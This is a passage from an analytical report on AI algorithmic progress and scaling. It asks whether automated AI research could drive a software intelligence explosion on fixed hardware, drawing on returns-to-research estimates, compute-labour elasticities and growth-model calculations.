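The exponent α is 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer, and 0.067 for an LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. At the error level used in the ablations, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. It was 29 times as efficient at a lower error level, which a Transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to reach, according to the fitted curve. The two Transformers had almost the same exponent, so the refinements since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

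Gundlach and colleagues also identified a scale-dependent gain from changing how developers divide training compute between model size and data. A rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 tells a developer with ten times as much compute to make the model about five times as large and use only about twice as much data. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases both by the same factor. The choice matters little at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but the older rule wastes much more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculate this gain from published formulas, assuming that developers followed the first rule and then the second, although for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

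The following breakdown extrapolates the results to a large 2023 training run of about 10^22 operations. The shares are calculated from the logarithms of the gains, because the gains multiply.

| Source of the gain | Compute saving at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements independent of scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
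| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

Better data and the many small improvements not counted here might explain the remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000-fold. For someone training with 10^16 operations, the same decade of algorithmic progress may have given only about a 20-fold gain, less than the roughly 32-fold that Moore's law alone gives in ten years.

Their results also show that measured progress can be steady even when nobody invents anything new. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with a growing budget. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63 per cent rate may overestimate future improvements on current models.

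The extrapolation is long, since the largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. If the true gap between the exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the measured results at 10^16 operations stay fixed, the total ranges from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. But the scale-dependent share may also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other.

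The two scale-dependent improvements account for 88 per cent of the gain, but some of that would have remained without hardware growth, because the Transformer would have beaten the LSTM on a fixed budget too, though by less. Forethought compares efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 using an earlier version of the experiments, which gave higher totals. The gain was 21,400-fold at the growing compute budgets of the time and 155-fold at a constant 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second, so growth in compute explains about half of the rate. But nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from adopting the Transformer, which developers could do only once.

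### The contribution of better data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may account for most of the recent progress. Patel and Han tested both data and model design in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published model design and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer model designs 3.7-fold.

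Changing both at once improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so a forecaster who did this would overestimate the total, as in the ablations. The annual gain of 1.57-fold is well below threefold, but it is among the most relevant figures for a hardware slowdown because Patel and Han held compute fixed and began after the switch to Transformers. They did not study synthetic data or reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), both of which have contributed a lot since 2024.

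Their budgets may also have been too small to show the full benefit of better model design. Patel and Han argue that many design improvements were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Data filtering may matter less at large scale, since a large model has the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. If so, better data would partly replace hardware for a small developer but help the largest companies less.

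Benchmarks also exaggerate how much a model's general ability improves with better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on random web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He expects Llama 2 to know far more about obscure internet forum posts from 2008 than Qwen3 does. Few customers want that knowledge, so better data still brings real gains in the skills that developers choose to train. But a human-level AI worker would need many skills that no benchmark covers, and it is less clear that such a worker would become cheaper at the same rate.

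### Progress without larger training runs

The evidence suggests that software progress does not come only from larger training runs. If it did, models would stop improving when the runs stopped growing, but Ho writes in the Epoch AI essay that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explain this more easily than scale does. He also compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same training compute, but the newer model does much better on a broad test of knowledge. From this comparison and other GPT models, he derives a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

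GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, which is further evidence that a developer can do as well with less. However, none of these cases shows what would happen if hardware as a whole stopped growing. OpenAI reports that its computing capacity, measured in gigawatts of electrical power, grew about threefold a year in 2024 and 2025, so it would have had more compute for experiments and for generating training data even if its training runs had stayed the same size. If OpenAI trained a small model partly on the output of larger ones, the comparison with GPT-3 leaves out some of the compute involved.

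Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that switching to early reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. But these models use much more inference compute for each answer, so the switch does not multiply the number of AI workers by ten.

A technique can require a large training run to work, but once runs are large enough, developers can refine it without more compute. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is like this. A model has to solve some of the problems before training can reward its successes, and small models stop improving sooner. Such a threshold could explain why Patel and Han found slower progress at 10^19 operations than Ho found at GPT-3's much larger budget. It also suggests that a hardware freeze today would slow software progress without stopping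 it, since developers could keep working on ideas that have only recently become practical.

### What happens when hardware slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume full dependence in their forecast of METR's time horizon:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Suppose the horizon doubles every four months while compute doubles every six. If compute growth then slows to one doubling a year, the horizon doubles every eight months. Tasks 64 times as long, which are six doublings away, would then be four years away instead of two. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker apply the equation to OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030. The delays are longest for the longest tasks and the highest reliability, because more of the progress towards those milestones falls after the slowdown. A slowdown in chips might take time to slow AI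 progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected compute growth to slow by around 2029 and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later.

Tadepalli uses the same research to divide past growth in the horizon between software and hardware. Software contributed 1.27 log points a year and training compute 1.50, so software's share was 46 per cent, with a range of 31 to 71. The capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues gives a similar 52 per cent. These shares were measured while both factors were growing, so they do not show how much progress would remain if compute stopped growing. Under the equation above, progress would stop, even though software's measured share was nearly half.

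The next table shows yearly growth in the AI population at three rates of hardware growth. It returns to the opening example, in which hardware and running efficiency each grow 2.5-fold a year, and assumes that training and inference hardware slow by the same proportion.

| Software progress that depends on hardware growth | Hardware grows 2.5-fold | Hardware grows 1.5-fold | Hardware stays constant |
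|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Half | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| All | 6.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

How much software progress depends on hardware makes no difference to the forecast while hardware keeps growing at its present rate. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in the AI population takes less than four years. If hardware growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, roughly what cheaper chips alone would provide, the same increase takes about five years if software progress is independent of hardware and eight and a half if it is fully dependent.

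The middle row has the most support. Forethought's comparison attributes about half of past progress to growing compute, and the 1.6-fold growth on constant hardware is close to Patel and Han's measured 1.57. But both results come from small models and leave out reinforcement learning, and the comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 fits the top row better. The prices in *The Price of Progress* are direct evidence on running costs, but they can't show which row is right because they all come from 2024 and 2025, when hardware was growing quickly.

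Even a well-measured past rate of software progress might not apply to larger machines. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes a new set of algorithms worth finding, and nobody knows how many the next set contains. If hardware stopped growing after training runs reached 10^32 operations, researchers might find many improvements that do nothing at today's scale. Scale also makes good ideas easier to recognise. With today's compute, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

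Governments face the same uncertainty when they consider limiting the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 operations. If algorithms improve threefold a year whatever happens to hardware, then after five years a run at the cap would match one 243 times larger using today's algorithms, so the agreement would also have to restrict research. If algorithms improve 1.57-fold a year, it would match one about ten times larger.

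## Whether software can keep improving on a fixed stock of hardware

All the measured rates of software progress come from years in which people did most of the research. If AI systems take over that research, better software will let the same chips run more AI researchers, which will improve the software further. Growth on constant hardware, about 1.6-fold a year by the middle estimate from past trends, could then accelerate. Chan and colleagues call this a software-driven intelligence explosion. It would not start if improvements became harder to find faster than the AI workforce grew, or if the AI researchers had too few chips for their experiments.

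### When progress accelerates

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the argument with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher, running on a fixed set of chips, writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the later doublings require only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the last, so the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, though real software would reach physical limits first.

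Research gets harder in both cases. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before, because the workforce has doubled in the meantime. The returns to research effort, r, express this as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If each doubling needs m times as much research as the last, then

r = log 2 ÷ log m

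length of each doubling, relative to the last = 2^(1/r − 1)

In the first case r is 0.63, and in the second it is 1.7. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time.

Progress can still be fast for a year if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that the arrival of millions of automated researchers might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the last, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite in under three months.

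### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before anyone automates research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees to get an r of 4. They advise treating this figure with especially great caution.

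Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced the estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on most, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. For language models the central estimate is 1.89, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For image recognition it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field. If the count leaves out neighbouring fields that contributed ideas and grew at a different rate, the estimate will be too high or too low.

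To show what such values would mean, Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of software efficiency = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (software efficiency)^β

λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress when they work at the same time, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and r is λ ÷ β. Averaged across Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. If research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 1.31 times as fast. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace would rise tenfold in about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

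A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress 2.6-fold, whereas most models cap λ at 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With a λ of 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. But the calculation is cautious in that it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump when millions of AI researchers first start work.

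A bigger problem is that the number of chips also grew during those years. If growth in compute was responsible for about half of past software progress, as the evidence on scale-dependent improvements suggests, the estimate of r for language models falls from 1.89 to about 0.95 when hardware is held constant. Eth and Davidson make a similar correction. They raise the historical estimates to a range of about 1 to 4 to allow for better post-training and new capabilities, then cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Each adjustment is a judgement that can change the estimate by up to a factor of two, so whether r is above 1 depends more on these judgements than on the data.

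Historical estimates of software progress measure how efficiently AI systems are trained, but the number of AI systems that can do research on a fixed stock of hardware depends on how efficiently they run. Nobody knows whether research effort improves the two at similar rates.

### Researchers and experiments

In estimating r from the number of researchers, economists implicitly assume that thinking is the only input to research. Whitfill and Wu add the compute that researchers need for experiments:

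dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(C, L)^λ

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency, A, improves. C is research compute, L is labour, and F combines the two with elasticity of substitution σ. The constant θ sets the scale, and φ is 1 − β, so a φ below 1 means that proportional improvements get harder to find. Labour is the number of human researchers plus the AI population, which grows in proportion to A. Whitfill and Wu hold all hardware fixed and work out the conditions under which the growth of A accelerates without limit.

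| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for an explosion | In terms of r |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Improvements must get easier to find |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | r × (1 − γ) must exceed 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r must exceed 1 |

When the elasticity is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require a φ above 1, in which case a constant number of human researchers could also have caused one. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the result depends on γ, the weight of compute in research. An explosion requires γ to be below 47 per cent if r is 1.89, and below 21 per cent if r is 1.26.

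To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu examine how AI laboratories responded to prices. A laboratory that keeps its costs down will use more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The elasticity measures how much more:

log(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

They collected 27 firm-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. The headcounts include operations and product staff. Some wages come from company accounts, and others from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rates for the chips each laboratory was probably using.

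With raw compute as the input, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58. This means that if wages double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory uses about six times as much compute per employee. Labour could then easily replace compute, and a large AI workforce could make progress with the same chips.

In the second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for frontier training. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

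The same data support opposite conclusions because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. Over the decade, the price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages, and the share of spending on wages also fell. That suggests laboratories were replacing labour with cheap compute. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. On that measure, laboratories were spending a growing share of their budgets on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

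The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments is constant by assumption. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second regression also controls for training compute, and because research compute is set at a third of that, the only remaining variation in the compute-to-staff ratio comes from headcount. The near-zero result is therefore little direct evidence about experiments.

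The result for raw compute is also fragile. The elasticity is 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when estimated using only data from 2020 onwards. It falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They call the results of their robustness checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold and would rule out an unlimited explosion unless φ were above 1.

But a bottleneck of that strength would take a long time to limit progress. Suppose research labour grows a thousandfold while research compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two inputs. At an elasticity of 2.58, research effort rises about 330-fold. At 0.89 it still rises 16-fold, and at zero it does not rise. Only an elasticity close to zero would stop software from speeding up when AI takes over the research.

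### Cheaper, smaller and better experiments

In the report with Eth, Davidson responds to the compute objection by arguing that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If developers learn to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments at that scale. The number of experiments could then grow even if the number of chips did not.

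Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make frontier training more efficient in the same proportion. If developers use the gain to train a more capable model, and useful experiments have to be close to that model's scale, they can run no more experiments than before. This objection does not apply if developers instead run more copies of an equally capable system. Experiments on that system need less compute as efficiency improves, so both inputs to research grow together and the elasticity between them no longer matters. Fixed hardware can therefore sustain a growing population of equally able researchers more easily than a succession of smarter ones.

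Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, extrapolating from experiments a thousandth of the size multiplies the number of useful experiments by 1,000, but a fixed multiplier does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Small experiments can also mislead researchers. The advantage of Transformers over older networks grows with scale, so researchers who tested both only on small machines would have underestimated it.

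Automated researchers could also waste fewer experiments. They could look for bugs before using any chips, choose more promising ideas and stop each run once its result was clear. They could spend more time on prompting and fine-tuning, which need less compute, or develop a new approach to AI that hardly uses training at all. The savings from catching mistakes are the most plausible, but they are limited by how much waste there is to cut. A new approach that hardly used training would not have this limit, but there is no evidence for one. Eth and Davidson accept that such workarounds might slow progress substantially, which is partly why they reduce r on fixed hardware.

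### Capability and efficiency must both improve

Most estimates of r assume that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli models the period when AI can do only some of it. In his model, an explosion requires both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same stock of compute has to cover all of them, so each gets less. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each condition, and both must exceed 1.

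For efficiency, he divides growth of 0.92 log points a year by the growth in research staff, 0.86 log points:

efficiency return = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

For capability, he needs to know how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do is shrinking. He infers it from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He combines this with the human completion times of 96 tasks on which METR tests AI systems. At those lengths, each doubling of the horizon hands over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work to AI. After he removes the contribution of larger training runs, the human-only share shrinks by 1.16 log points a year, or about two-thirds. With an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks,

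capability return = 1.16 ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) = about 3.45

Capability is well above the threshold, but efficiency is only just above it, so a fall of about 6 per cent in the efficiency return would prevent an explosion in the model.

The inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. In 49 per cent of them, both returns exceeded 1. In another 37 per cent, only the efficiency return was too low. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations are firmer evidence that the efficiency condition is harder to meet, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of them.

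Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. The next table repeats his calculation with other rates from research on algorithmic progress, keeping his figure for growth in research staff.

| Source of the efficiency rate | Gain per year | Efficiency return |
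|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, only gains independent of scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Patel and Han, training compute held fixed | 1.57-fold | 0.5 |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, running costs | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Ho, best guess | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The two lowest rates come from attempts to separate software progress from the growth of training runs, and both give a return far below 1. These attempts used small models, but they most closely address what software can do on fixed hardware. Running costs most closely match the efficiency that Tadepalli's model requires, and they give a return above 1. His central result is close to the threshold because it averages estimates that fall on both sides of it.

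Tadepalli's model omits experiment compute, so even if both returns exceed 1, the shortage of experiments that Whitfill and Wu describe could still prevent an explosion. The model also treats an AI that is better than any human at choosing research directions as only more efficient at that task. Such an AI might accelerate research more than the model predicts, and might also find ways to make progress with fewer experiments.

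### The time each generation takes

Even with plenty of ideas and experiments, a new model takes time to train. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can last three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model effectively ten times as large in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

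Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how such delays affect mathematical models of growth. He defines the generation time as the time between one AI system and the improved system it helps create. Most economic models treat improvement as continuous, which lets growth reach infinity at a finite date. If improvement comes in steps, that can happen only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could make the generation time arbitrarily short.

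He illustrates the idea with an old model by Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, computers would be only 64 times as fast after four years, and their speed would then double every month.

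Progress can still accelerate when the generation time is fixed, because each generation can improve on the last by a larger factor. If λ and β take Chan and colleagues' average values, each generation takes three months, and the first doubles software efficiency, then efficiency becomes infinite in under eight months in the continuous model. In the model with discrete generations, it grows 48-fold in a year, compared with 16-fold without acceleration. Ruling out infinite growth therefore does little to address concerns about the next few years.

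Adding more researchers may also help less than these models assume. Chan and colleagues, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell on the limits of parallel research, warn that economists have tested the equations only against growth rates of a few per cent a year. They also note that some problems must be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are. The equations partly account for this through λ, but they hold λ constant. If λ falls as the workforce grows, r will fall with it, and estimates based on a few thousand human researchers will be too high for millions of artificial ones.

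Data could also become scarce. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning can make up for this in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. AI research is partly checkable too, since a system can test a change to its software and measure the result. Biology depends more on slow real-world experiments, so software might improve much faster in some subjects and hardly any faster in others.

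### How strong the feedback is now

AI systems already help with AI research, so the feedback exists to some degree. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and eight other economists ask when it would become strong enough to accelerate progress with no growth in human labour or hardware. Chan and colleagues, citing this analysis, write that productivity gains from AI have not reached that point but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

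A research note from METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, describes the paper's calibration as very loose and a first draft. The note finds no overwhelming evidence that data, experiments or other bottlenecks would make an acceleration die out, and concludes that a long and rapid one cannot be ruled out. The most uncertain link is how much an improvement in AI's capabilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

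The companies' own reports mostly measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research is going. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. OpenAI and Google report that their staff use AI in nearly all technical work. A rare measured gain comes from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system whose improvements cut the training time of the company's language models by 1 per cent. That equals about four days of progress at Tadepalli's pooled rate.

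Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Tadepalli's model gives a rough estimate of how much this could speed up research. If AI can do 26 per cent of the tasks, and AI labour is free and unlimited, total research effort can rise to at most 2.2 times what the human staff could manage alone, at his elasticity of 0.61. A tenfold increase would require AI that can do at least 59 per cent of the tasks.

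The same figures can be used to check Tadepalli's capability return. At Anthropic, the share of work that still needed closer human involvement fell from 99 to 74 per cent in five months, a rate of 0.70 log points a year. Tadepalli's inputs imply a rate of about 2.5 log points a year, before he removes the contribution of larger training runs. Using Anthropic's rate instead, and attributing the same proportion of it to software, lowers the capability return from 3.45 to just under 1. Five months at one company is very little data, and Anthropic may supervise AI more closely than it needs to on some tasks. But the comparison suggests that the capability return is less certain to be above the threshold than his simulations imply.

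## One growth model run with each way of counting

In Hanson's main growth model, a machine worker gets cheaper exactly as fast as its chips do. A forecaster can add software progress while keeping every other assumption the same, to see how much that choice alone changes the results.

### Adding a software term

Let s be the rate, in log points a year, at which better software cuts the compute that one machine worker needs. In *GATE*, the cost of a unit of effective compute is 1 divided by the product of hardware efficiency and software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add. If hardware prices fall at a rate d, a machine worker gets cheaper at d + s. Ordinary computers, which help workers instead of replacing them, still get cheaper only at d. Once machines have replaced human labour, output grows at

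g = (a + α(d + s) + γd) ÷ (1 − α − β − γ)

With Hanson's values for the exponents, general technology and hardware prices, this becomes

g = (0.01 + 0.25 × (0.347 + s) + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ 0.23

growth of machine population = g + 0.347 + s

The next table uses three values of s: 0, which counts only hardware; 0.92, Tadepalli's pooled estimate of efficiency progress (2.5-fold a year); and 2.30, the tenfold yearly gain in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Hanson published only the growth rate and doubling time in the hardware-only column. The other figures are new calculations using his parameters. They show how sensitive the model is to s and are not forecasts.

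| | Hardware only | Software improves 2.5-fold a year | Software improves tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress (s) | 0 | 0.92 | 2.30 |
| Growth of output, log points a year | 0.45 | 1.45 | 2.95 |
| Output after one year | 1.6-fold | 4.3-fold | 19-fold |
| Doubling time of output | 18 months | 5.7 months | 2.8 months |
| Machine population after one year | 2.2-fold | 15-fold | 270-fold |
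| Hardware running it, after one year | 2.2-fold | 6-fold | 27-fold |
| Fall in wages over one year | 29% | 72% | 93% |

The calculation for the middle column starts with the price of a machine worker, which falls by 0.347 + 0.92 = 1.267 log points a year. Multiplying by the labour exponent of 0.25 gives 0.317. Cheaper ordinary computers add 0.02 × 0.347 = 0.007 and general technology adds 0.01, for a total of 0.334. Dividing by 0.23 gives output growth of 1.45, so output doubles every 0.693 ÷ 1.45 = 0.478 years, or 5.7 months. The machine population grows by 1.45 + 1.267 = 2.717 log points a year, which multiplies it by e^2.717, or about 15, each year.

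The last column probably counts some hardware progress twice, because part of the tenfold gain comes from falling prices, which partly reflect cheaper chips. If the price of a machine worker falls tenfold a year in total, s is 1.96 instead of 2.30. The population then grows about 130-fold a year, half as much as in the table, but the doubling time of output only lengthens from 2.8 to 3.2 months.

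Uncertainty about hardware prices matters much less. Tadepalli cites hardware price-performance improving about 1.3-fold a year, slightly slower than Hanson assumed. Using that rate lowers output growth by 0.10 in every column. By comparison, Tadepalli's range for efficiency progress, from 0.42 to 2.02, gives doubling times from about nine months down to three months.

### Why software raises growth twice

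At s = 0.92, software progress multiplies the number of machine workers that each unit of spending buys by 2.5 every year, on top of any gains from hardware. Labour has an exponent of 0.25, so this directly adds 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.23 to the growth rate of output.

The economy then reinvests the extra output in factories, computers and more machine workers. The exponents on these inputs add up to 0.77, so the first round of reinvestment adds 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.18, the next adds 0.14, and so on. Including the initial 0.23, the series adds up to 0.23 ÷ (1 − 0.77) = 1.00, which is the gap between 0.45 and 1.45 in the table. Cheaper labour directly supplies less than a quarter of the increase, and reinvestment supplies the rest.

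Reinvestment also speeds up the growth of the machine worker population. Multiplying 2.2-fold hardware growth by a 2.5-fold software gain gives 5.6-fold growth, but the population in the model grows 15-fold because the richer economy also buys chips faster. The hardware that runs machine workers grows sixfold a year in the middle column and 27-fold in the last one. So software progress in this model depends on much more hardware growth rather than replacing it.

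New software can also improve chips that are already installed, but the model leaves this out because Hanson assumes that investors buy a machine worker that never improves. At 5 per cent interest and s = 0.92, a $10,000 machine worker would have to earn about $13,200 a year, mostly to cover its loss of value as newer ones get cheaper. If its owner could install the new software on the old chips, $4,000 would be enough. Allowing such upgrades would not change the growth rates in the table, but investors would start to replace human workers about a year earlier.

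### When chips and factories cannot keep up

*GATE* cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years for a chip factory and assumes that the cost of adding compute rises more than quadratically with the speed of expansion, whereas in Hanson's model investors get new capital immediately. At the growth rate in the middle column, output would grow 10- to 24-fold in the time it takes to build a chip factory.

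A fixed construction delay would postpone the acceleration and lower output, but it need not lower the eventual growth rate. A lasting limit on how fast manufacturers can expand chip production would lower that rate. Suppose hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly its recent rate, however rich the economy becomes, and machines already do nearly all the work. The next table, also calculated for this report, gives output growth in log points, with doubling times in brackets.

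| | Hardware only | Software improves 2.5-fold a year | Software improves tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capital grows with output | 0.45 (18 months) | 1.45 (5.7 months) | 2.95 (2.8 months) |
| Hardware grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.97 (8.5 months) | 1.66 (5 months) |
| Hardware grows 2.5-fold and other capital 4.3% a year | 0.28 (30 months) | 0.51 (16 months) | 0.85 (10 months) |

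In the middle row, factories, roads and other ordinary capital still grow as fast as output. The machine population grows 2.5-fold, 6.3-fold or 25-fold a year, depending on software. The 25-fold figure appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In the bottom row, ordinary capital keeps growing at its pre-transition rate, so the economy cannot reinvest its gains any faster than it does now.

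Each log point of software progress adds 1.09 to output growth in the top row, 0.50 in the middle row and 0.25 in the bottom row. More than three-quarters of software's effect in Hanson's model therefore depends on how quickly people and machines can build physical things. Even in the bottom row, the most cautious of the three, a 2.5-fold yearly software gain almost halves the doubling time.

Hardware-only growth is slightly faster in the middle row than in the top one because 2.5-fold growth in chips exceeds the 2.2-fold growth in Hanson's model.

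Physical limits would eventually end the growth in the top row. *GATE* caps usable compute at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, based on highly efficient chips using energy equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight that Earth receives. At the rates in the first table, hardware would grow from the 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 to the cap in about 25 years with no software progress, 11 years at s = 0.92 and 6 years at s = 2.30. Hardware would reach the cap sooner with faster software progress because the economy would buy chips faster.

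### If software slows along with hardware

Holding s constant is hard to justify if software progress depends on hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats compute for experiments as the only input to algorithmic research, so software efficiency soon grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experiment compute.

In this scenario, the rate at which hardware gets cheaper starts at Hanson's 0.347 and halves every four years, while s starts at 0.92 and falls in the same proportion. The hardware running the machine workers grows sixfold a year at the start, 2.5-fold a year after four years and 1.6-fold a year after eight. Software progress stays at about half the growth rate of hardware throughout, as the research on compute slowdowns would suggest. For comparison, the table includes a run without software progress and one in which s stays at 0.92. The table applies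 the steady-growth equation separately at each date, ignoring the time the economy needs to adjust.

| Time since the start | Doubling time, hardware only | Doubling time, software slows with hardware | Doubling time, software progress constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 18 months | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |
| 4 years | 34 months | 11 months | 6.7 months |
| 8 years | 57 months | 21 months | 7.3 months |
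| Eventually | 16 years | 16 years | 8 months |

When software slows with hardware, growth eventually returns to 4.3 per cent a year, the same as before machines replaced labour. Once the price of machine workers stops falling, the machine workforce grows only as fast as output, and only the 1 per cent improvement in general technology drives growth. In this model, therefore, replacing human labour keeps growth high only if the price of machine workers keeps falling.

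Software progress still makes a large difference before it fades. Over the first ten years, output rises 11-fold with hardware alone, about 1,200-fold if software progress slows with hardware progress, and about 235,000-fold if software progress continues at a constant rate. These totals are far too large to take literally, but the gap between the last two shows why it matters whether software progress depends on hardware.

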